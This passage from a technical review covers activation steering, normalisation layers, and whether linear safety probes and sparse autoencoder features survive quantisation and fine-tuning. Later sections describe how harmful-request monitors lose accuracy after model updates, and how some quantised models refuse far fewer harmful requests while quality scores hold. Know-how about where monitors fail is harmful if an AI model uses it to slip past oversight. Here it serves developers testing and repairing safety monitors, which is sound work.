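With t = 5, an activation at position 1 moves by 4, and one already at 5 doesn't move. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues tested is a one-sided version of this rule. It reduced harmful responses overall, but it could still have made some responses worse.

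Adjusting the amount in this way prevents the overshooting that ordinary steering can cause, but it doesn't help when a prompt responds in the wrong direction. In the invented example, using α = 1 on prompts A and B and α = −1 on prompt C, which responds in reverse, would give m values of 3, 1 and 3, raising the average from 1 to about 2.3. A method would have to predict which prompts need the negative coefficient. In multiple-choice tests the answer letter gives a partial clue, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer letters, and earlier conversation can also reverse a vector's effect.

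## How do normalisation layers affect probes and steering?

Normalisation layers rescale every activation to a standard size before the next computation, so the effect of a steering vector depends on how large it is relative to the activation. The same coefficient can change the direction of activations a lot in one model and very little in another. Probes are less sensitive to normalisation, as long as the activations they score are about as large as those they were fitted on.

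### How normalisation removes size

The size of an activation h, written |h|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models use, divides each of the d coordinates by their root mean square r:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / r, where r = |h| / √d

The weights γᵢ, one for each coordinate, are learned in training. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ and adds a learned offset βᵢ:

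LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ(hᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

Doubling every coordinate of h also doubles r, μ and σ, so neither output changes. (Real models add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes almost no difference here.)

This means one can divide a steered activation by |h| without changing what the next layer receives:

(h + αv) / |h| = h/|h| + (α|v|/|h|) · v/|v|

Both h/|h| and v/|v| have length 1, so the dose is the ratio α|v|/|h|. If v is at right angles to h, steering turns the activation by an angle θ, where

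tan θ = α|v| / |h|

A ratio of 1 turns the activation by 45°, a ratio of 10 by 84° and a ratio of 100 by 89°. As α grows, RMSNorm's output approaches

γᵢ√d · vᵢ / |v|

which no longer contains h. The next layer then receives the same input at every steered token, whatever the text says. This may be one reason why large coefficients make generated text worse.

### The same coefficient in four models

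In *Steering Under Compression*, a study of quantised models, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the average activation size halfway through four instruction-tuned models. The table uses these averages to calculate the effect of a hypothetical steering vector of length 1 at right angles to the activation.

| Model | Average size | Turn with α = 8 | α needed for a 40° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 40° | 8 |
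| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 38° | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 1.7° | 224 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 1.1° | 338 |

A developer who copied the coefficient from Llama to Gemma might wrongly conclude that Gemma can't be steered. Bhandari and Wade found that Gemma needed a range of coefficients about ten times as wide as the other three models did, and that larger activations were associated with wider ranges across all four. Activation size can't be the only factor, because Gemma's activations were 43 times as large as Llama's but only 1.5 times as large as Qwen's. Real steering vectors also differ in length, and later layers may respond to them more strongly in some models than in others.

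Activation size can also vary within a model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats activations at a given layer as nearly equal in size. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found this roughly true of the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but not of Gemma, where sizes varied much more from prompt to prompt. A fixed steering coefficient therefore turns some of Gemma's activations further than others, which could make the effects of steering vary even more between prompts.

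### Why activations grow with depth

In most current language models, each layer adds an update to the residual stream, which tends to make the stream grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for this. If L layers each add an independent random update of length 1, the updates are on average at right angles to one another. The expected squared length of their sum is L, so its length is about √L. A later layer needs an update of about that length to change the stream much, which creates pressure during training for later updates to be larger.

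Activations grow less regularly in real models. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured activation sizes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They grew rapidly in the early layers, changed little in the middle and rose steeply near the output. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts were similar in size throughout.

With a fixed coefficient, the steering vector is therefore smaller relative to the activations in a late layer than in an early one, so an experiment that uses one coefficient at every layer partly compares different relative sizes. The vector's relative size can also shrink after it is added. Adding a vector of length 8 to activations of size 10 gives a ratio of 0.8. If the activations later grow to 40 and no layer amplifies the vector, the ratio falls to 0.2.

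Later layers may also cancel part of the change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed too. They suggest that this helps explain why steering has to be so strong, though a steering vector might not trigger the same correction as a layer's own update.

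### Normalising before or after the update

The growth depends on where a model normalises. If F is the computation in one part of a layer, the two basic designs are:

pre-normalisation: h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

post-normalisation: h_next = Norm(h + F(h))

GPT-2 and most current language models use pre-normalisation, while the older BERT uses post-normalisation. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* that, of the two, only post-normalisation limits the size of the residual stream.

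In a post-normalisation model, steering with a given coefficient should therefore change the stream by a more consistent proportion across layers. But normalising the stream after steering permanently shrinks its original content. In a pre-normalisation model, the original content stays in the stream at full size, although every later layer receives a normalised mixture of that content and the steering vector.

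Gemma 2 normalises both the input to F and its output, but not the stream. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists normalising the output among the ways to limit growth. Gemma's activations were still the largest of the four in the table, so normalising the output doesn't guarantee small activations. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that this design is also why Gemma's activation sizes vary so much.

### When one coordinate dominates

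In 2024 Sun and colleagues described massive activations, a few coordinates of a language model's hidden states that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Normalisation divides every coordinate by the same number, and one huge coordinate makes that number larger, so all the other coordinates shrink.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1. Its root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged apart from the learned weights. If one coordinate rises to 640, the root mean square becomes

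√((640² + 4,095) / 4,096) ≈ 10

and the other 4,095 coordinates shrink to about a tenth of their previous values. A steering vector spread over those coordinates shrinks just as much. It is still as large as before relative to the ordinary content, but the next layer receives both at a tenth of the strength.

This makes the angles in the table harder to interpret. If a few huge coordinates account for most of |h|, a steering vector may turn the whole activation by only a degree or two while changing the ordinary coordinates considerably. Measuring |h| without the largest coordinates would help show whether this is happening.

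In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the shrinking effect directly in Wan2.1-1.3B, a video generation model. They changed the dominant coordinate at selected tokens and measured the next layer's updates there. Setting the coordinate to zero increased the updates to 1.3–1.5 times their normal size, while setting it to 2.5 times its largest value anywhere in the video roughly halved them. The model uses pre-normalisation, so the same mechanism should operate in language models, though the size of the effect could differ.

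### The direction that LayerNorm deletes

LayerNorm removes one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), from its input. Adding the same number to every coordinate raises the mean by that number, and LayerNorm cancels the change when it subtracts the mean. If every part of a model receives the residual stream through LayerNorm, steering along this direction has no effect at any strength. A probe on the raw activations could still detect a difference along it, even though the model can't use that difference.

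RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it deletes no direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked this on 14 models with randomly initialised weights. In all nine LayerNorm models, the output didn't vary along the predicted direction. They found no such direction in the five RMSNorm models. LayerNorm's learned weights γ rescale the coordinates after the subtraction, so the missing direction in the output is (1/γ₁, 1/γ₂, …) rather than (1, 1, …).

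LayerNorm deletes one direction from the activations, but this rarely matters for an ordinary steering vector. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the deleted direction, so LayerNorm removes very little of the vector.

### A vector that worked only after normalisation

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case in which normalisation seemed to block steering. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improved a model's answers to mathematics problems. They added each vector to the output of a single layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average scores on six mathematics benchmarks when answers were generated either by sampling from the model's probabilities or by choosing the most probable token at each step.

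| Where the vector was added | Sampled answers | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Layer 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Layer 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| Layer 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalisation recovered most of the loss, so they concluded that the normalisation limited the effect of the earlier vectors.

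Weakening alone can't explain the result. A vector added after layer 24 stays in the residual stream, which bypasses the normalisation and carries it to the output of layer 25. If the vector hadn't affected layer 25's computation, it could have worked at that output as well as a vector trained for that position. It may instead have changed the computation in a harmful way, or training may have failed to find a good vector. The new vector entered only the attention part of layer 25, so its success doesn't show that the old one would have worked there. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no similar dip around those layers.

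### Probes before and after normalisation

A linear probe on raw activations can be sensitive to size even when the model isn't. Its score is

s = w·h + b = |h|(w·u) + b, where u = h/|h|

If b is not zero, whether an activation with direction u crosses the threshold also depends on |h|. The invented probe from the introduction, with w = (1, 0) and b = −3, gives a harmful prompt at (5, 2) a score of 2. Halving the activation to (2.5, 1) lowers the score to −0.5, so the probe misses the prompt, although RMSNorm would pass the same input to the next layer in both cases.

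Normalising activations before fitting the probe prevents this, but it also discards any information in their size. Aparin and Gaintseva tested how much that information matters by training probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes on activations scaled to length 1 were nearly as accurate as probes on raw activations, while probes given only the size had accuracy close to chance.

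Vigneaux and colleagues found the same for grammar in GPT-2. Their probes applied a linear map to each word's activation, so that the squared distance between two words approximated the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. At their best layers, probes recovered 77.55% of the links from raw activations and 77.41% from normalised ones. Normalisation lowered the score by an average of 0.50 percentage points across all the positions they tested. The difference exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where activation sizes grew sharply.

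A linear map can absorb LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned weights, and the offset cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. The division by σ differs from token to token, so a linear map can't absorb it. The small difference in scores therefore suggests that this division removed little grammatical information.

Both studies fitted separate probes to raw and normalised activations, so they don't show whether a probe trained on one would work on the other without retraining. It probably wouldn't, because the normalisation layer's learned weights rescale every coordinate. The studies also didn't test whether probes on normalised activations are more reliable than probes on raw ones when a new dataset or an updated model changes the size of the activations.

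### Steering without changing the size

Norm-preserving steering turns an activation towards v and keeps its size the same. Suppose v has length 1, and let n be the direction, also of length 1, of the part of h at right angles to v. To reach a target cosine similarity c with v, the rule is

h′ = |h| (c·v + √(1 − c²)·n)

For example, let h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The activation h has size 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. With c = 0.8, the rule gives (4, 3), which still has size 5. Ordinary steering with α ≈ 2.33 gives (5.33, 4), which has the same direction as (4, 3) but size 6.67.

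*Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates activations within a plane that contains the steering direction. If P is the part of h in that plane, and b₁ and b₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles within it, then

h′ = h − P + |P| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

This formula preserves the activation's size, contrary to what Dang and Ngo argue, because it replaces P with another vector of the same length in the same plane. For example, if the plane consists of the first two coordinates and θ = 0, (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), and both have size 13. The formula does erase differences in angle between activations within the plane, because it sets them all to the same angle instead of turning them all by the same amount. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the method for this and reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage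 points in its sycophancy tests.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared several steering rules on the same seven models, applying them to every token three-quarters of the way through each model. Turning every token to the same target while keeping its size gave the best results on the intended behaviour, even at c = 0.5. But at high targets it greatly increased perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) and reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary addition, with α adjusted at each token to reach the same target, did much less damage.

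They then kept the direction fixed and multiplied the size by factors from 0.9 to 1.2. At c = 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and the behavioural scores varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the multipliers. Since 1.2 was the largest multiplier they tried, a larger one might have worked better.

The next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same values whether or not the steered activation has been scaled up. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a larger activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. The scaling can matter only when layers add their updates to the residual stream. With a multiplier of 1.2, an update of the same length is 83% as large relative to the steered activation. If later layers respond badly to a strongly steered activation, scaling it up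 may limit the damage by making their updates relatively smaller.

This explanation fits another of their comparisons less well. When they added the same vector to every token, restoring each activation's original size afterwards made little difference. This may be partly because the rules treat unusual tokens differently. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activations differ markedly in size from the others. Adding a fixed vector barely turns a very large activation, whereas a fixed target turns it as far as any other.

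*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes each token's target proportional to its existing alignment with the steering direction, rather than turning every token to the same target, so that unrelated tokens turn less. Steering fewer tokens can also help. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested ordinary addition and a norm-preserving method on four models and five tasks. They found that steering only a short stretch starting at the last prompt token, sometimes only that token, often kept much of the intended effect and did less harm to the model's general abilities.

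## Does a probe survive quantisation and fine-tuning of the model?

A frozen probe usually ranks inputs almost as well after quantisation as before. Fine-tuning damages the ranking in some experiments and hardly affects it in others. Even if a probe still works, the model's behaviour may have changed. Some quantised models write about as well as the originals but refuse far fewer harmful requests.

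### How quantisation works

Developers usually store each of a model's weights with 16 bits. The simplest way to use fewer, called round-to-nearest, divides a block of weights by a common scale c and rounds the results to whole numbers. The computer stores c and the whole numbers, and multiplies them together again when the model runs. With n bits, the largest whole number is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, which is 7 for 4 bits. The scale is

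c = (size of the largest weight in the block) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

The table shows an invented block of four weights, first without an outlier and then with one.

| Bits | Original weights | Stored numbers | Weights after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 7, −3, 2, 1 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 4 | 7.00, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 7.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 7.00, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 127, −6, 3, 1 | 7.00, −0.33, 0.17, 0.06 |

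In the first row, c is 0.1 and no weight changes by more than 0.04. In the second row, the outlier raises c to 1, so the other three weights all round to zero. With 8 bits, the grid is fine enough to keep the small weights despite the outlier. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured the error this kind of rounding causes in Gemma-2-2B. The average relative error was 1.2% with 8 bits and 21% with 4 bits, and it roughly doubled with each bit removed.

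Weight-only methods leave the activations at 16 bits, and several reduce the damage from rounding. NF4 uses 16 values, spaced more closely near zero, where most weights lie. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. AWQ uses sample texts to find the weights that multiply large activations, and scales those weights up before rounding so that they lose less precision.

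W8A8 methods store both weights and activations with 8 bits. Activations are harder to round because a few of their coordinates are massive, like the outlier in the table. SmoothQuant, a W8A8 method, shrinks those coordinates and enlarges the matching weights so their products stay the same. INT8 and INT4 are number formats rather than methods. The common INT8 implementation in the bitsandbytes library also rounds activations during multiplication but keeps the outlier coordinates at 16 bits.

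A rounding error e in an activation changes a probe's score by w·e, where w is the probe's weight vector. If e points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of its length typically lies along w, so even a fairly large error should barely change the score. Fine-tuning changes a model systematically, so there is less reason to expect the resulting changes in activations to be nearly perpendicular to w.

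### A benchmark with 2,520 tests

In the benchmark mentioned in the introduction, Duan tested frozen probes after quantisation and after fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the XSTest probe a monitor for refusal and compliance, but its labels describe the prompt, not the model's reply.

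Five of the 12 updates were quantisations: INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W_new = W + BA

B has few columns and A has few rows. With 16 of each, as in Duan's experiments, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 131,072 new numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Duan trained separate corrections for general instruction-following, safety, and rewriting text to remove personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, which made six variants. For the seventh, Duan used QLoRA to train a safety correction on top of a model already quantised to NF4.

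Duan tested six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the data. Three of the quantised formats were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Combinations | Median AUROC change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
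| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantised models, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of combinations. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan varied that cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07. Quantisation did little damage at any layer depth, while fine-tuning lowered AUROC at most depths, with QLoRA doing the most damage in the middle layers.

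The 2,520 results are far from independent, because they come from two models and four datasets, and probes trained on overlapping samples resemble one another. The two LoRA rows are almost the same experiment, since merging a correction barely changed which probes failed. The table is weak evidence for Duan's conclusion that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. Safety training itself may explain part of the gap.

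### Which probes lost the most

The next table gives medians over all 12 updates. Its last two columns show the percentage-point change in the share of positives caught when the threshold allows a false positive rate of 5% or 1%.

| Property | AUROC before | AUROC change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −13.8 | −6.7 |
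| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −8.7 | −10.0 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −6.9 | −11.7 |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −1.7 | −3.3 |

AUROC exaggerates some of these differences because it changes slowly near 1. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is again the distance between the class averages in units of their spread, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Applying this formula to the medians gives a rough estimate of how much separation each probe lost: 32% for personal information, 12% for both harmful requests and high-stakes situations, and 8% for XSTest. Only the probe for personal information was clearly more fragile than the rest. Duan suggests that such a narrow property may depend on less prominent directions in the activations,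 and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information.

A small drop in AUROC can come with a larger drop in the share of positives caught at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probe lost 0.014 AUROC but caught 11.7 percentage points fewer positives at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are imprecise, because each test set had at most about 150 negatives, so a 1% rate allows a single false alarm. They also assume that the developer resets the threshold after the update. The false positive rate at the old threshold can change even when AUROC doesn't, but Duan did not measure it.

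### Predicting and repairing the damage

Duan also trained a predictor to estimate the change in AUROC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and how well the probe separated the classes. For families of update left out of its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a language model left out of its training, the advantage was small (0.67 compared with 0.64). The predictor could help a developer decide which probes to test first, but the probes would still need testing.

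Retrained probes had recovered most of the lost performance, so Duan tried to translate the new activations back into the old form. This requires running the same prompts through both models, without labels, and fitting a matrix A that brings A·h_new close to h_old. The old probe then computes

s = w·(A h_new) + b

For example, if fine-tuning had rotated every activation by 30°, A would rotate them back. In a separate set of 216 combinations, 111 probes needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the most fragile probes, those for personal information, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matrices fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse, which suggests that the method worked by matching the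 two models' activations.

Realignment restores the ranking but not necessarily the threshold. When Shire and Kim applied it to a set of released model updates, the false positive rate often differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a matrix. They describe each activation h by its angles to the activations a₁, a₂ and so on that the same model computes for a fixed set of reference texts:

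rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (|h||aᵢ|))

Rotating every activation in the same way leaves these angles unchanged, so it can't affect a probe trained on them. In the main version of the method, h joins the activations from all layers into one list. These probes lost less performance than ordinary ones after model updates, and some also worked on different models. For predicting the correct answers to MMLU questions, a test of general knowledge, average AUROC was 0.962 on the model they were trained on and 0.959 on others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so a probe still needs to be tested on the task in question before it is reused on a different model.

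### Probes that survived distillation

Tsatsos found much less damage after much more training. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The table gives the XSTest results for the distilled models.

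| Base model | Old probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned. In the instruction-tuned models, it turned by 17° to 34°. Across all eight successors, the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

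A probe can survive such a rotation partly because a moderate rotation lowers its performance only slightly. A rotation of 30° leaves the old probe with 87% of the separation, which by the formula for AUROC lowers a score of 0.92 to about 0.89.

A direction can also turn without reducing the gap between the classes that the old probe measures. Suppose the difference between the class averages changes from (4, 0) to (4, 2.3). The direction has turned by 30°, but the gap along a probe with w = (1, 0) is still 4. The update has added a second signal at right angles to the first, and using it requires a new probe.

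Tsatsos's results fit a mixture of the two. New probes on the distilled models did slightly better than the old probes had on the base models, so the classes had become easier to separate. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the new probes' separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles alone predict. This pattern comes from only four models and was not consistent in the instruction-tuned ones. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", had turned by similar amounts, so the angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

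Tsatsos could not rule out larger losses because XSTest has only 450 prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change in AUROC extends down to −0.045, close to Duan's cutoff for a large drop.

The probes also responded partly to the appearance of harm, and this fault survived the update. Their lead over the best text-only classifier was already smaller on OR-Bench than on XSTest. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts.

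### Why the two studies differ

The choice of dataset probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, and the XSTest probes were also the most stable in Duan's benchmark. However, Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and found that ordinary probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) after LoRA training on a few hundred examples of refusals.

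Probe performance also depends on the layer. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on his training data, while Duan combined results from six fixed layers. Shire and Kim tested 16 released updates, some on two datasets. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the chosen layers but fell by as much as 0.106 at others.

Duan's probes read one token at the end of the chat template, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt in their main tests, but also tried reading only the last position. For one update to the open model OLMo-2, switching to the last position turned an AUROC gain of 0.003 into a loss of 0.048. The switch may not be the only cause, because they also chose a new layer and a new penalty on large weights for that test, and the update had changed the prompt format.

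The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference. DeepSeek's distillation was far more extensive than a typical LoRA run, yet it did less damage. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, the false positive rate at the old threshold moved furthest from its target after 25 steps. The rate also moved much more after training on safety data than after training on general instructions. The median change in AUROC over these nine runs was only about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for LoRA in Duan's benchmark.

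No study has varied these factors one at a time. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore cannot reliably predict whether a probe will still work, and should retest it. A full retest seems less urgent after quantisation alone, but the evidence comes mainly from two models in Duan's study, and three of the five quantised formats were tested on only one of them.

### When the probe survives but the behaviour doesn't

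A probe for harmful requests measures whether a model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but to refuse, the model must also act on that distinction. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the safety and writing quality of 51 versions of six models, which had up to about 7 billion parameters, in several formats. In nine of the quantised versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality score improved or fell by no more than 2. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions that used AWQ or GPTQ with 4 bits.

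The table shows some of the worst cases. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference answer.

| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

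Rounding alone seems unlikely to raise a quality score by 8 points, so another difference between the versions, such as the software or prompt format, may have contributed. The number of bits doesn't determine the result either. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, refusal rates as judged by another language model changed by less than 3 points in versions with about 4 to 8 bits. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six 4-bit versions after further safety checks.

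The internal measurements did not identify the dangerous versions. In every AWQ and GPTQ version, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original direction, including the three whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of the harmless versions as well as the dangerous ones. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals was more informative. It flagged all ten versions that Kadadekar considered dangerous or nearly so, but Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same models.

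Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission which found that a frozen probe for harmful requests can keep its AUROC in a compressed model that no longer refuses reliably. Kadadekar did not test this kind of probe.

Later tests found smaller and less consistent changes. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts from each of several safety tests. Compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7% in INT4. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% in INT4 but fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Both changes for harmful requests are about 4 points on 300 prompts and could be due to chance.

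In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 quantisation raised compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of highly repetitive replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore have been nonsense that the automated judge didn't classify as a refusal.

### Features can change while the model seems to improve

Quantisation can also affect tools that analyse activations in more detail than a probe does. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers use it to look for features with a recognisable meaning. In his study of rounding errors, Duan applied the same autoencoder to activations from the original Gemma-2-2B and from quantised versions given the same text. He counted a feature as surviving if its values in the original and quantised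 models had a correlation above 0.9, and as badly damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features badly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Quantising the model to 7 bits lowered its perplexity, so it seemed to improve, even though almost a fifth of its features changed noticeably. The 6-bit version also seemed better than the original under a different measure of perplexity. These improvements may be quirks of the test, because the original model's perplexity was unusually high (459 in the main test and 46 in the other). The damage to the features doesn't depend on how perplexity is measured.

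Duan's results are compatible with the good results for probes. Duan used simple round-to-nearest quantisation, whereas methods such as GPTQ and AWQ are designed to do less damage at 4 bits. Requiring a correlation of 0.9 across tokens is also stricter than requiring a probe to separate two classes, which it can do with somewhat noisier scores. Weak features also suffered most, and researchers usually train probes on properties with a strong signal. With 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of features with the highest peak values survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

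The autoencoder as a whole may also remain useful after many of its features have changed. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this with pruning, which sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. After they removed half the weights in the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the original autoencoders reconstructed the activations only slightly worse than new ones trained on the pruned models. Single features can change even when reconstruction is good on average, so a researcher who relies on one feature needs to check it in the compressed model.

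## Does steering survive quantisation, and how can one tell?

Steering vectors have mostly kept working on models quantised to 8 or 4 bits, though researchers have only tested this on small models. These tests need care because quantisation can weaken a model even without steering, and the same coefficient can have a different effect in each format. A high cosine similarity between the vectors from before and after quantisation is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two estimates would differ if the direction hadn't changed.

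### Comparing costs at equal effect

Steering often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks, so a fair comparison of this harm between formats has to hold the intended effect constant. Suppose a full-precision model reaches the desired tone with a steering coefficient of 4, but its quantised version needs 5. If a researcher used 4 for both, steering would seem to do less harm to the quantised model only because it had changed that model less.

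Bhandari and Wade avoided this problem in their study of instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they ran at full precision (16 bits), in INT8 and in NF4. They set a target effect, usually half the largest effect they had measured at full precision, and found the coefficient α* that reached it in each format. They then measured accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems:

cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

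The table shows the cost of steering in each quantised format minus the cost at full precision, with 90% intervals, for vectors that made the text more positive or negative. A positive number means that quantisation increased the cost.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
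| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Bhandari and Wade had decided to call two formats equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero. The combined INT8 result met this standard but the combined NF4 result did not, so NF4 could be slightly better or slightly worse. The coefficients needed were also similar, at 0.74 to 1.12 times the full-precision ones.

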